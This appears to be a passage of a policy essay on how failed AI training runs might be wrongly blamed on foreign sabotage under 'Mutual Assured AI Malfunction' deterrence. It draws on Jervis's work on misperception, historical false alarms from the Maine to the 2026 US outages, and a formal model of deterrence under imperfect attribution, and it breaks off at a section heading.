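In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis argues that people commonly see the behaviour of others as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is. They underrate accidents, coincidences and small causes with large effects, and see "coordinated actions, plans, and conspiracies" instead (quoted in Domsalla, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*). He adds that people rarely give enough weight to confusion and stupidity as explanations. The victim of another country's harmful actions also tends to overestimate how far the harm was intended.

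His explanation is partly that people want events to fit together, and partly that they know more about how their own side works than about how the other side does. Officials know that their own government's policy often results from bargaining and that its departments may pursue different policies, although they too readily assume that their own agents follow instructions. They see only the finished action of a foreign government, and a single plan is the simplest way to explain it.

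The evidence in Jervis's article is mostly historical. In the late 1880s the United States and Germany were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. Each government assumed that its own agents were following orders, and mistook the actions of the other side's agents for official policy. The article also cites writers who saw the same tendency in domestic life. In labour disputes, each side tends to think that headquarters controls the other side. In the US House of Representatives, Democrats and Republicans each tended to think the other party was more disciplined.

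These cases concern things that another government or group really did, but a failed chip may involve no foreign action at all. Jervis's argument covers it only if people also see intention in events that nobody caused. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), written for CIA analysts, collects experiments and cases that bear on this. Its chapter *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1999) describes how Londoners in the Second World War explained the pattern of German bombing and used their theories to decide where to live and when to take shelter. A later analysis found that the hits were close to random. People had noticed the few clusters that fitted their theories and overlooked the many hits that did not.

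Random failures in a training run would cluster too. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected stops in 54 days, an average of nearly eight a day. If they had fallen at random, there would still have been one or two days with 14 or more, and two or three days with three or fewer. An engineer who saw 14 failures on the day after a diplomatic quarrel might find the connection hard to dismiss.

The wartime example is an imperfect parallel, because an enemy really was bombing London and Londoners were wrong only about the pattern. The same chapter describes a closer one. When research psychologists got results they hadn't expected, they rarely attributed them to chance and always found a more persuasive cause. An engineer whose model turns out worse than predicted is in much the same position.

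Training and experience affect what people see in ambiguous material. In a 1961 experiment that Jervis cites, Hans Toch and Richard Schulte showed unclear pictures to beginning and advanced students of police administration, and the advanced students saw more violence in them. Jervis stresses that the result does not show which group was more accurate. He makes the same point about British diplomats, whose work had taught them to watch for aggressors. Before the First World War, the Foreign Office's permanent officials overestimated German aggressiveness. In the 1930s, opponents of appeasement were more likely than its supporters to have professional experience of foreign affairs, and this time their suspicion was justified.

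A company's departments may divide in a similar way. Jervis describes a study that asked business executives to analyse the same invented case with the whole company's interests in mind, yet their answers largely reflected their own departments. Security staff could suspect an intruder where hardware engineers suspect a bad chip, and both might sincerely believe the logs support them.

Later research has done little to settle how strong or how common the tendency to see central planning is, and no later experiment seems to test it directly. Jervis's historical examples can't measure it, because he chose cases that illustrate his point and there is no count of the times when observers correctly recognised an accident. Heuer's chapter draws on many experiments showing that people attribute others' behaviour too much to character and too little to circumstances, but that is a related but different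 error. Heuer also warned that psychologists might find his summaries oversimplified. In *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988), Jervis wrote that wars and misperceptions are too varied for any definitive conclusions about how one affects the other.

His advice about evidence is sounder, because it follows from Bayes' rule. People often treat a fact as proof of their theory when it fits another theory equally well. In April 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards Norway. They expected the ships to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic, and took the course as confirmation. The course also fit an invasion of Norway, which followed. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations was close to 1, so the sighting should not have made anyone more confident in either. Similarly, a falling test score in an AI model often fits accident and sabotage about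 equally well.

### Who gains from the verdict

The discussion so far has assumed that investigators only want to find the truth. But the people who explain a failed training run usually have something to lose, and Jervis observes in the book, as Domsalla quotes him, that rewards and punishments often make it "in the actor's interest to have biased perceptions".

A manager who spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a bad design might rather blame sabotage than admit his mistake, and so might a chip supplier whose product is unreliable. A declared threat makes the excuse more believable and therefore more tempting. Security staff have mixed motives, because an attack proves that their work matters but may also show they failed to prevent it.

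A government that receives the manager's report should ask how often he would blame sabotage after a real attack and how often after his own mistake. If the rates are 80% and 40%, his accusation has a likelihood ratio of only 2, which would raise a 5% prior probability of sabotage to less than 10%. If officials treat the accusation as the result of an investigation, they could easily start a crisis over a design mistake.

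Companies also have reasons to hide attacks. Investors may sell, customers may leave, and the government may demand control over the company's security or restrict its work. Outsiders usually can't check what a company says, as with ByteDance's account of its losses in the intern case. A company's statement that a failure was an ordinary fault is therefore weak evidence against sabotage. If a company would make that statement after every accident and after 60% of attacks, hearing it should lower a 5% probability of sabotage only to about 3%. Hidden attacks also lead other developers and their governments to underestimate how common sabotage is.

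### The Shakhty trial

Under Stalin, the Soviet state treated industrial failures as crimes. In 1928 the secret police arrested 53 engineers and managers from Shakhty, a mining town in the North Caucasus. The authorities accused them of plotting with the coal mines' former owners to sabotage the Soviet economy. A show trial opened in Moscow that May. The court sent 34 to prison and sentenced 11 to death, though the authorities commuted some of the death sentences. In 1930 another show trial convicted a group of scientists and economists of plotting a coup through an alleged underground organisation of engineers.

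Soviet law had a crime called "wrecking", which included deliberately giving wrong orders to damage state enterprises. A separate clause, added in 1927, covered people who failed to do their duties or did them carelessly. On paper, both required a counter-revolutionary purpose, but in practice prosecutors could apply the charges to almost anything that harmed the economy. An engineer whose pump broke down because of a mistake could be charged with a crime. Jervis's article cites research by Nathan Leites, a scholar of Bolshevik thinking, that Soviet leaders seemed to believe nothing happens by accident.

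Under such a system, engineers had good reason to repair a fault quietly, leave it out of the records, or blame a colleague before someone blamed them. It is hard to know how often they did so, because successful concealment leaves no trace. A loyal engineer who had made a mistake would want the logbook to disappear as much as a saboteur would, so a missing logbook no longer helped to tell them apart. Confessions didn't help either if the police could obtain them from anyone.

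AI companies can't imprison their staff, but an engineer who expects dismissal or a counter-intelligence inquiry after every odd failure faces a milder version of the same choice. Restarting a job and leaving the failure out of the report takes a few seconds. If staff report only 300 of the 400 failures in a typical run, the company will come to treat 300 as normal. A later team that reports all 400 will appear to have a third more failures than usual, and a company already worried about sabotage may start looking for an attacker.

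## Accidents that were blamed on foreign enemies

Long before anyone trained an AI model, people suspected foreign sabotage when machines failed. The five cases below run from the explosion of an American battleship in 1898 to a series of American computer outages in November 2026. In three of them, investigators settled on an ordinary cause. Experts still disagree about the battleship, and there is no public finding for most of the North Korean and Iranian missile failures.

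| Case | What failed | Who came under suspicion, and why | Later finding | Time to correction | What happened meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Maine, 1898 | A battleship exploded in Havana | Spain; bent plates suggested a mine | Probably a coal fire, though some experts favour a mine | 78 years | The United States went to war with Spain |
| Illinois water pump, 2011 | A pump burned out | Russian hackers; a login from a Russian address | A contractor had logged in while on holiday | 12 days after the official report | An intelligence warning and press coverage |
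| Phobos-Grunt, 2011–12 | A Mars probe never left Earth orbit | The United States, by implication; the probe failed out of Russia's view | A computer restart, officially due to radiation | About three weeks after the hint | No formal accusation |
| North Korean and Iranian missiles, 2016–19 | Missiles and space rockets failed | The United States; reported sabotage programmes and high failure rates | None in public for most failures | None | A reported North Korean inquiry; an American denial of one explosion |
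| American outages, 2026 | Air traffic control, email, banking and other systems | Unnamed hackers or states; many failures within days | Separate technical faults, according to officials | 18 days to a detailed account of the flight stoppage | Official denials, an FBI role, panic buying |

### The battleship Maine

On the night of 15 February 1898, the American battleship Maine blew up in Havana harbour, killing more than 260 of the roughly 350 men aboard. Cuba was a Spanish colony in revolt, and the United States had sent the ship to Havana three weeks earlier, after riots there. Theodore Roosevelt, then assistant secretary of the navy, wrote privately the next day that he believed Spanish treachery had sunk it. But the ship's captain, Charles Sigsbee, asked in his first telegram that the public suspend judgement.

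A naval court of inquiry spent about four weeks hearing survivors and divers. Part of the keel had bent upwards into an inverted V and some bottom plates had bent inwards, so the court concluded that a mine under the hull had set off the ammunition in the ship's forward magazines. It said it could not tell who was responsible. The court did not call Philip Alger, a navy explosives expert who had told a newspaper that an accident inside the ship was more likely. An accident would have reflected badly on the navy.

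Spanish investigators had much less access to the wreck and reached the opposite conclusion. Their witnesses had seen neither the column of water nor the dead fish that an underwater explosion would normally produce. Spain had proposed a joint investigation, but the United States declined. In April Spain offered to accept the verdict of impartial experts in advance. In his message asking Congress for authority to intervene in Cuba, President William McKinley said he had "made no reply" to the offer.

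In 1911 engineers built a dam around the wreck of the Maine and pumped out the water. A second navy board decided that the magazine explosion had bent the keel, but it still found signs of a mine farther back. In 1976 Admiral Hyman Rickover, who had led the development of American nuclear submarines, published *How the Battleship Maine Was Destroyed*. Two engineers working with him, Ib Hansen and Robert Price, studied the photographs from 1911 and found no damage that only a mine could explain. They thought the most likely cause was a fire in a coal bunker next to a magazine. The Maine carried a type of coal that can ignite by itself, and the cruisers New York and Cincinnati had both had bunker fires.

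The dispute continued, and for the centenary *National Geographic* commissioned a computer study from a naval engineering firm, Advanced Marine Enterprises. The firm found that a coal fire could have heated the ship's magazine enough to set it off, but that a small mine could also explain the plates bent inwards. Its specialists disagreed about which was more likely. An accident still seems the better explanation, since nobody has produced a piece of a mine or identified anyone who laid one.

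The Spanish-American War began ten weeks after the explosion. The loss of the ship probably brought war closer, though popular accounts often go further and say it caused the war. The Cuban revolt was already three years old, Spain had forced Cuban civilians into camps where a great many died, and some American politicians had long wanted to intervene. McKinley used the Maine mainly as proof that Spain could not keep order in its own harbour, an argument that did not depend on a Spanish plot. It is impossible to know whether Spain and the United States would have stayed at peace without the explosion.

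### The Illinois water pump

In November 2011 a pump burned out at a small water utility near Springfield, Illinois. A repairman looked through the control system's records and found that someone had logged in from a Russian internet address five months earlier. The login used the account of Jim Mimlitz, whose company had helped set up the system.

The utility reported this, and the news reached the state's "fusion centre", an office where state and federal agencies share intelligence. On 10 November the centre reported that hackers had stolen passwords from the software supplier and burned out the pump by switching the system on and off. Joe Weiss, a specialist in the security of industrial controls, made the report's contents public a week later, and newspapers described the incident as possibly the first foreign cyberattack to damage an American utility.

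Mimlitz was on holiday in Russia with his family that June when the utility asked him to look at some data, so he logged in from his phone. He later told *Wired* that a single phone call to him would have settled the matter, but nobody called him before the centre issued its report. On 22 November the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI said they had found no evidence of an intrusion.

The pump had also had problems before, and it broke down five months after the login. Both facts made an attack less likely, but the Russian address seemed to carry more weight. A 2012 Senate investigation found that Homeland Security officials had presented the claim as fact in a daily intelligence briefing. Readers could easily have taken the briefing as independent confirmation of the centre's report, although both were based on the same login record.

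The false alarm also provoked a real intrusion. A hacker calling himself "pr0f" thought the government was playing down the danger, so he broke into the control system of a water plant in South Houston, Texas, and posted pictures to show how easy it was. Anyone who linked the two events would have mistaken them for a campaign against American water supplies.

### A Russian Mars probe

Phobos-Grunt, a Russian spacecraft meant to bring back soil from a moon of Mars, reached Earth orbit in November 2011, but its engine never fired to send it on to Mars. It fell into the Pacific on 15 January 2012.

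A few days before the probe fell, Vladimir Popovkin, the head of Russia's space agency, told the newspaper *Izvestia* that he did not want to accuse anyone, but that powerful means of interfering with spacecraft now existed. He found it odd that Russian craft often failed on the side of the Earth that Russia could not see. Another newspaper, *Kommersant*, reported a theory that an American radar in the Marshall Islands had accidentally disrupted the probe.

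Russia's ground stations could track only part of each orbit, so many failures would occur out of their view by chance. This one occurred over South America because the mission plan called for the engine to fire there. Russia had also lost several other spacecraft that year, so another ordinary failure was plausible.

In early February the official investigators rejected the radar theory. They concluded that two channels of the onboard computer had restarted at the same time, probably because charged particles from space had hit imported memory chips. Some outside specialists doubted this explanation and suspected a programming or design error, because the Earth's magnetic field shields low orbits from much of this radiation and the fault had appeared within hours of launch. The evidence made interference unlikely, but investigators could not establish exactly what had gone wrong because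 the probe had sent back little data about the failure and they could not recover its computer.

### North Korean and Iranian missiles

The missile failures come closest to the situation that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would create, because the targets had good reason to believe that a sabotage programme existed. In March 2017 David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times that President Barack Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme, to spoil test launches before takeoff or in the first seconds of flight. Many North Korean missiles had since exploded, veered off course or fallen into the sea.

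The Musudan, a missile with enough range to reach the American base on Guam, had the worst record. Seven of its eight launches in 2016 failed (88%). North Korean engineers had modelled it on a Soviet missile that, according to Sanger and Broad, failed in only 13% of its tests. How strongly this gap suggests sabotage depends on whether the Soviet missile is the right comparison.

If every launch had a 13% chance of failing, at least seven of eight launches would fail in about one in 225,000 such series. But that rate comes from a Soviet missile built by experienced engineers, which may be the wrong comparison. Vanguard, an early American rocket, failed in eight of its 11 attempts to launch a satellite between 1957 and 1959. At that rate, at least seven of eight launches would fail about 31% of the time. If sabotage made each launch 90% likely to fail, this would happen 81% of the time. The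 likelihood ratio in favour of sabotage is therefore about 180,000 using the Soviet failure rate and only 2.6 using Vanguard's.

Both figures assume that the launches were independent. One design flaw can ruin a whole series, so they probably were not, and an accidental run of failures is more likely than either figure suggests. An AI developer that switches to unfamiliar chips, as DeepSeek did, also lacks a good baseline for comparison.

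Several specialists thought the missile failures were ordinary. John Schilling, an aerospace engineer who analysed North Korean rockets, pointed to the Musudan's difficult engine and rushed schedule. North Korea made its first three attempts within two weeks, which left almost no time to find and fix faults. Schilling also doubted that hackers could easily reach a missile with no network connection. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, noted that the failures were concentrated in new designs, while older missiles mostly worked. That pattern is normal for a young programme, but it would also fit sabotage aimed at the most threatening new missile.

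Later events didn't settle the question either. In 2017 North Korea turned to missiles with a different engine, and by the end of November it had successfully flown three new types, two of them intercontinental. The change of design could have fixed the problem whether the Musudan's engine was bad or the Americans had tampered with its parts or software.

Sanger and Broad cited widespread reports that in autumn 2016 North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-un, had ordered an investigation into whether the United States was behind the missile failures. North Korea has not published any findings. Its investigators would have had little to examine, because a missile that explodes or sinks destroys most of the evidence. The engineers they questioned would also have had a reason to blame sabotage, because their government punished failure harshly.

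The Americans were not sure either. Some officials told the two reporters that the attacks had delayed North Korea by years, while others put more of the delay down to bad manufacturing and incompetence. A saboteur who slips a weak component into a supply chain may never learn which rocket it ended up in, or whether that rocket would have failed anyway. So even an attacker who wanted to be honest with the target might not know which failures it had caused.

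In February 2019 the same two reporters described a similar programme against Iran. They said it had begun under President George W. Bush and passed faulty parts and materials to Iran's missile and space industry, and that the Trump administration had accelerated it. Officials had asked the newspaper to withhold some suppliers' names because the work was continuing. Iran had just failed twice in a month to put a satellite into orbit. Over the previous 11 years, 67% of its orbital launches had failed, compared with about 5% of similar launches worldwide.

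The worldwide figure is a poor standard for Iran because countries with decades of experience carry out most launches. Iran's own earlier record is hardly better, because if the sabotage programme had been running since the Bush years, that record already included its effects. Iranian engineers would then have had no period without sabotage to compare with the latest failures. An AI developer could have the same trouble if an intruder had been in its systems since its first large training run. Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister, told NBC News that sabotage was quite possible and that Iran needed to look into it carefully.

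On 29 August 2019 a rocket exploded on the launch pad at Iran's space centre in Semnan province. The next day President Donald Trump posted a detailed photograph of the damage that analysts thought an American spy satellite had taken. He wrote that the United States "was not involved in the catastrophic accident" and wished Iran good luck in finding the cause. A few days later an Iranian government spokesman said the country's experts blamed a technical fault and did not suspect sabotage.

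The two governments agreed in public about this explosion, which is unusual between enemies, but each would have had reasons to say the same after a successful attack. The United States would have wanted to protect a secret operation, and Iran would have wanted to hide that its enemies had access to its supply chain. Trump's denial also covered only one of the year's three failures, so it could have made silence about the other two look like an admission.

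An accident is still a good explanation for the August explosion, since inexperienced launch crews have often lost rockets on the pad. The public evidence doesn't show whether the other failures were accidents or sabotage. Knowing about the sabotage programmes made every failure more suspicious but didn't help anyone tell which ones were accidents. Neither country is known to have retaliated for a particular failed launch.

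### The American outages of November 2026

On the afternoon of 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped departures across the country because radio and radar signals had become unreliable at 17 of its 22 regional centres. Departures resumed after almost five hours, but airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack* (2026).

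Microsoft's email service had broken down the day before. Over the next few days, Chase bank, United Airlines, Apple, the Marriott hotel chain and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying service, all reported technical trouble (ABC News, *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears*, 2026). The NSA's classified internal network slowed down during maintenance.

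The evidence for an attack was mostly the timing of the outages. Stuart Madnick, a professor of information technology at MIT, said he had no inside information but called the outages "a highly unlikely sequence of events". Rodney Gullatte, who runs a security company and tests clients' systems by breaking into them, said he was sure it was an attack once the NSA's network failed. *This Is A Cyber Attack. All Day* (Jones, 2026) quotes both men and adds that other people with long experience of hacking blamed routine software updates.

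Officials denied an attack from the first evening, but they were less certain then than they were later. On 13 November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin saw no "footprints" of an attack but said nothing was completely certain, AP reported. Two days later, the FBI was helping with the investigation and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy had still not ruled out an attack (Ma, 2026, *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have hit the FAA*). By 17 November, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was "fairly confident" that neither hackers nor a foreign state had caused the outages (WOKV, *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns*).

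Meanwhile the explanation of the ground stop became more specific:

- On 13 November, Mullin said new equipment had overwhelmed an older system.
- On 14 November, Duffy blamed a faulty router, a device that directs traffic through a network, as Boggs (2026) reported in *What caused the FAA ground stop?*
- On 15 November, the FAA said its network had received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. AviationPros' *Texas Router Installed by L3Harris Probed in FAA Ground Stop Investigation* reported that the agency traced the flood to two sites, in Texas and Arkansas. When L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blocked both, the network stabilised.
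- On 30 November, L3Harris said two types of router were incompatible, and that a recent switch from copper wire to optical fibre had made the problem worse.
- On 1 December, FAA chief Bryan Bedford told Congress that a technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, had tried to install a new router on 21 October and failed. He tried again on 13 November without knowing that the fibre line had a fault, and forced the installation through. This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026).

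The early evidence fitted an attack fairly well. Hackers often disable a system by flooding it with traffic, and Bedford compared the incident to such an attack, except that the flood came from inside the network. Officials also said that 68 earlier installations of the same device had gone smoothly, according to WSOC-TV's *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground stop*. Blocking the two sites showed where the flood came from, but hackers controlling the routers could also have caused it. Bedford's account was stronger because it gave a sequence of events that others could check, starting with a failed installation three weeks before the outage.

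The companies involved also had little reason to hide an attack. An attack would have given L3Harris an excuse, but it gave a technical explanation instead. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the router, said it believed the device had worked as the installer configured it. The companies and the government dispute who was at fault, but all describe an accident.

The analysis was still preliminary on 1 December (WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop*). Duffy then asked his department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris, and claimed that the company had still not handed over its network logs from that day (Jalopnik's *FAA Details Arkansas Network Problems That Ground Stopped An Entire Country*). If he is right, the government publicly ruled out an attack without seeing some of the most useful records. An AI developer that rents its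 computing power could likewise depend on logs held by a supplier that may be to blame.

Clayton attributed the number of failures in one week to organisations repairing security flaws faster than before, partly because AI tools were finding more of them, and said that systems sometimes fail when they restart after such repairs. Senator Mark Warner, an opposition Democrat who often oversees the intelligence agencies' work, gave a similar account. If they are right, Madnick's coincidence is less remarkable, because the failures shared a harmless cause and were not independent.

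But this explanation covers only some of the outages. Microsoft blamed a defect that had gone unnoticed since July, along with a shift in traffic and reduced capacity, and the FAA was replacing old wiring. Some of the outages therefore probably coincided by chance. The attention probably also made the cluster seem larger, since in a normal week few people would have heard that customers could not log in to a hotel's website.

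Official denials and a fairly detailed technical account left many Americans unconvinced. In a survey that began on 18 November, after the main denials, 46% of likely voters thought the outages were part of a coordinated cyberattack, 28% thought they were a coincidence and 26% were unsure (Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*). This was a single poll, and it asked about outages at Microsoft, Apple, banks and websites rather than the ground stop in particular.

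Shoppers bought so much food, water and batteries that analysts raised their target price for shares of the warehouse chain Costco (The Straits Times' *Tech paranoia intensifies in US after outages roil public trust*). Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official view and report by 1 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). On 19 November a source close to the White House said that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had lost his job (Reuters' *Trump ousts cyber director after tech outages spark criticism*). Al-Aqidi observes in *America's outages expose a crisis of trust* that the timing made it easy to wonder whether officials knew more than they were saying.

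The government accused no foreign state and did not retaliate. But days after the denials, reports emerged that the FBI was investigating an apparent breach of a national police database. There was no immediate sign of a link to the outages. A real intrusion can happen in the same week as several accidents, and officials who have just spent days reassuring the public may find it harder to disclose it.

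### Coincidences and missing records

In each case, suspicion rested largely on a coincidence: a ship exploded in a hostile harbour, a Russian address appeared in a log, a probe failed out of sight, missiles failed repeatedly, or many systems broke down in one week. People seldom asked how often the same coincidence would occur without an attack. When someone did ask, the evidence for sabotage usually became weaker, as with the planned position of the Russian probe.

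The speed of a correction depended mainly on whether the evidence survived and someone was willing to explain it. Mimlitz could clear up the Illinois login in one conversation. The FAA could trace a technician's steps because he, his equipment and some of the records were still there. The Maine, however, lay in the mud for 13 years before engineers could examine it properly, and the failed missiles were mostly in pieces. A failed training run could be easy or hard to explain, depending on which logs and checkpoints survive.

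The accusers also showed more restraint than one might fear. Only the sinking of the Maine was followed by a war, and that war had other causes. But none of the later failures killed as many people, and in several cases officials hinted at a culprit without making a formal accusation. It would be risky to assume that a government would show the same restraint after losing an AI project it considered vital to its survival.

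These five cases cannot show how often suspicions of sabotage are wrong, because all of them were chosen for the suspicion they aroused. They leave out the far more numerous failures that everyone correctly took for accidents, the attacks that people suspected and confirmed, and the attacks that passed for accidents, as Stuxnet did for a time. The missile failures may include real sabotage, so it isn't certain that all five cases were false alarms. Even if they were, they would not help predict whether the next failed training run will be an accident.

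## Whether deterrence by sabotage needs correct attribution

In most of these cases, officials who suspected a foreign enemy made no formal accusation. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) argue that deterrence by sabotage can work even if nobody identifies the saboteur. They are partly right, because a state can discourage a rival's project by making it likely to fail, and the rival can see that danger without knowing who is responsible. But a developer that mistakes sabotage for a technical fault gets no warning from it, and one that blames the wrong state may still retaliate.

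### The objection and the reply

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective. One is that a state knows who fired missiles at it and can strike back at the right country. They doubt that AI meets this condition, because advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communications, and an autonomous swarm might have no clear operator to punish.

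Their examples are attacks carried out with AI, but the objection also applies to attacks on AI projects. Investigators of a broken training run first have to work out whether anyone was responsible, and then who.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025) answered that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, and that "MAIM also doesn't depend on attribution". Under MAIM, a state disables a rival's project before it succeeds, even if the rival has not attacked anyone. The risk of sabotage can therefore discourage a project whether or not anyone can trace the sabotage.

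A simple calculation supports them. Suppose a project costs C, success would be worth V, and saboteurs will ruin the project with probability q. If there are no other risks, the project is worth starting only if

(1 − q) × V > C.

This condition does not include the saboteur's identity. If success is worth three times the cost, the developer should give up once q exceeds two-thirds, whether the danger comes from one state or five. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a developer that continues will have to spend heavily on protection, even if nobody attacks. That expense also doesn't depend on who the saboteur is.

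### Whether the risk of failure is enough

By the same calculation, if success is worth 100 times the cost, the developer should give up only if q exceeds 99%. Supporters of MAIM think superintelligence could let one state dominate all the others, so by their own account V is enormous and sabotage would have to be very effective to deter a developer.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that sabotage can be so reliable. He distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an unwanted action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which penalizes the action even if it succeeds. He thinks sabotage would only delay a project, because the developer can return to a checkpoint saved before the damage. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both projects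 slowed but continued. He admits that the sample is limited.

Abecassis also expects developers to notice interference long before training ends, because they track a model's performance closely. Silent corruption can leave the loss almost unchanged, so Abecassis may be too confident. Even so, a saboteur may have to choose between damage small enough to pass for a fault and damage large enough to stop a project.

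*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises a related problem in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that halts its project loses roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it may risk continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would still be useful if a rival kept going, because the threat would slow the rival and steer it towards less dangerous methods.

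Abecassis concludes that if denial is too weak, MAIM would have to rely on punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Attribution would then matter more, because a state that suffers a power cut as punishment for its AI project will change course only if it knows that somebody caused it, and why.

### Punishing the wrong party

Hendrycks and Khoja's reply is about the decision to pursue a project. If a run fails and the developer's government believes, rightly or wrongly, that a foreign state caused the failure, it must also decide whether to retaliate. The claim that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation gives that government no reason to hold back.

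A state considering sabotage also has to consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case its threat to sabotage an American project would not be believable. The threat becomes more believable if China expects to escape detection. Poor attribution can thus strengthen MAIM's threat and also make any retaliation more likely to hit an innocent state.

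Hendrycks and Khoja answer warnings about escalation by arguing that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is partly true, because states would have reasons to sabotage each other anyway. But following Hendrycks and Khoja's advice would add to the danger, because a state would also announce its threat of sabotage, and an announced threat makes every later failure look more suspicious.

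### Sabotage as a message

Hendrycks and Khoja also want sabotage to send a message. They suggest that states gradually escalate their response to a dangerous project, to show growing discomfort and a willingness to go further. If all other communication has failed, they write, "early escalations themselves act as a message that a line has been crossed".

Sabotage can deter its victim only if the victim recognizes it as sabotage. If a saboteur secretly corrupts part of a training run and the engineers take it for a hardware fault, they will replace some chips and carry on, with no reason to reconsider the project. Even repeated failures may only persuade them to change their methods, much as North Korea turned to a missile with a different engine.

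If the project continues after what the saboteur considers a clear warning, the saboteur may take this for defiance and move to a harsher attack. The developer, unaware of the earlier sabotage, would see this as the first attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a rival that protects its project and ignores demands "despite intermediate escalations" has amply confirmed its hostile intentions. That conclusion is justified only if the rival knew about the earlier attacks, or if the saboteur had also made its demands openly.

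A victim may also know what happened and prefer not to say so. When Israel attacked a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) cites this case and suggests that Iran could have had similar reasons for not blaming anyone at first for Stuxnet. A saboteur who hears nothing can't easily tell whether the victim missed the attack or chose to tolerate it.

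If a software bug ruins a training run a week after a rival threatens sabotage, the developer may conclude that the rival has carried out its threat. The rival might be tempted to take credit, because the developer would find the claim hard to disprove.

A saboteur could solve the problem by telling the victim privately what it had done. To be believed, it would have to reveal something only the attacker could know, such as the exact step at which it altered the data. The victim could use that information to find and fix the weakness. The saboteur would also give up its ability to deny the attack, one of the advantages of covert sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend continuing talks between rivals, and an open warning followed by an open attack would be much easier to understand. Their argument that sabotage sends a message works for open attacks, but their argument that attribution is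 unnecessary matters most for covert ones.

### Misjudged progress and proposals from 2026

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold worries more about mistakes made before an attack. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a surge towards superintelligence, and sabotage a harmless project. Each side might also strike first because it expects the other to. An unexplained failure could add to this pressure, because a government that blames a rival for it may suspect that the rival is clearing the way for its own project.

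Other researchers at RAND suggest ways to make sabotage matter less. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. A developer that can absorb the loss of a training run has less need to find a culprit quickly. But resilience also weakens the threat of sabotage that MAIM depends on, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

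### A model with several suspects

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a mathematical model of how uncertain attribution affects deterrence. It covers cyberattacks in general, with one defender and several potential attackers. If the defender is the government of an AI developer and the attackers are states that might sabotage it, the model helps answer whether the government can deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate.

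The game has two stages:

1. At most one of the potential attackers gets an opportunity. It knows how much it would gain and decides whether to attack.
2. The defender receives a signal, which stands for all its evidence, such as the servers involved and the style of any malicious code. The signal may look like business as usual, or it may suggest an attack and point more or less clearly to someone. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

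A misleading signal can cause any of the three errors: a false alarm, a missed attack or misidentification.

The solution is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Baliga and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one. In it, attacker i attacks when it has the opportunity if

xᵢ > Σₛ (πᵢˢ − π₀ˢ) × rᵢˢ.

Here xᵢ is state i's gain from attacking, relative to the harm that retaliation would do to it. πᵢˢ is the probability that the defender sees signal s if i attacks, π₀ˢ is the probability that it sees s if nobody attacks, and rᵢˢ is the probability that it retaliates against i after seeing s. Σₛ sums over every signal except business as usual. A state attacks if its gain is greater than the extra risk of retaliation that the attack brings. The risk it would face anyway from false alarms does not deter it.

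Suppose the only warning sign is an unexplained change to the training code, which appears in 50% of cases with an attack and 5% of cases without one. If the defender retaliates against the suspect 60% of the time when it sees such a change, an attack raises the risk of retaliation by 0.45 × 0.6, or 27 percentage points. If careless engineers make these changes often enough to raise the 5% to 40%, an attack adds only 6 points, and a much smaller gain makes sabotage worthwhile. Frequent accidents therefore weaken deterrence even if the defender is just as ready to retaliate.

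The defender has a condition of its own. It retaliates against i after signal s if

yᵢ > 1 − βᵢˢ,

where yᵢ is the benefit of retaliating, measured against the extra cost of hitting an innocent state, and βᵢˢ is the probability that i is guilty. If yᵢ is one-quarter, the defender has to be more than 75% sure. The probability of guilt comes from Bayes' rule, so it depends on the evidence and on how often each state is likely to attack.

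### Why one aggressive state emboldens others

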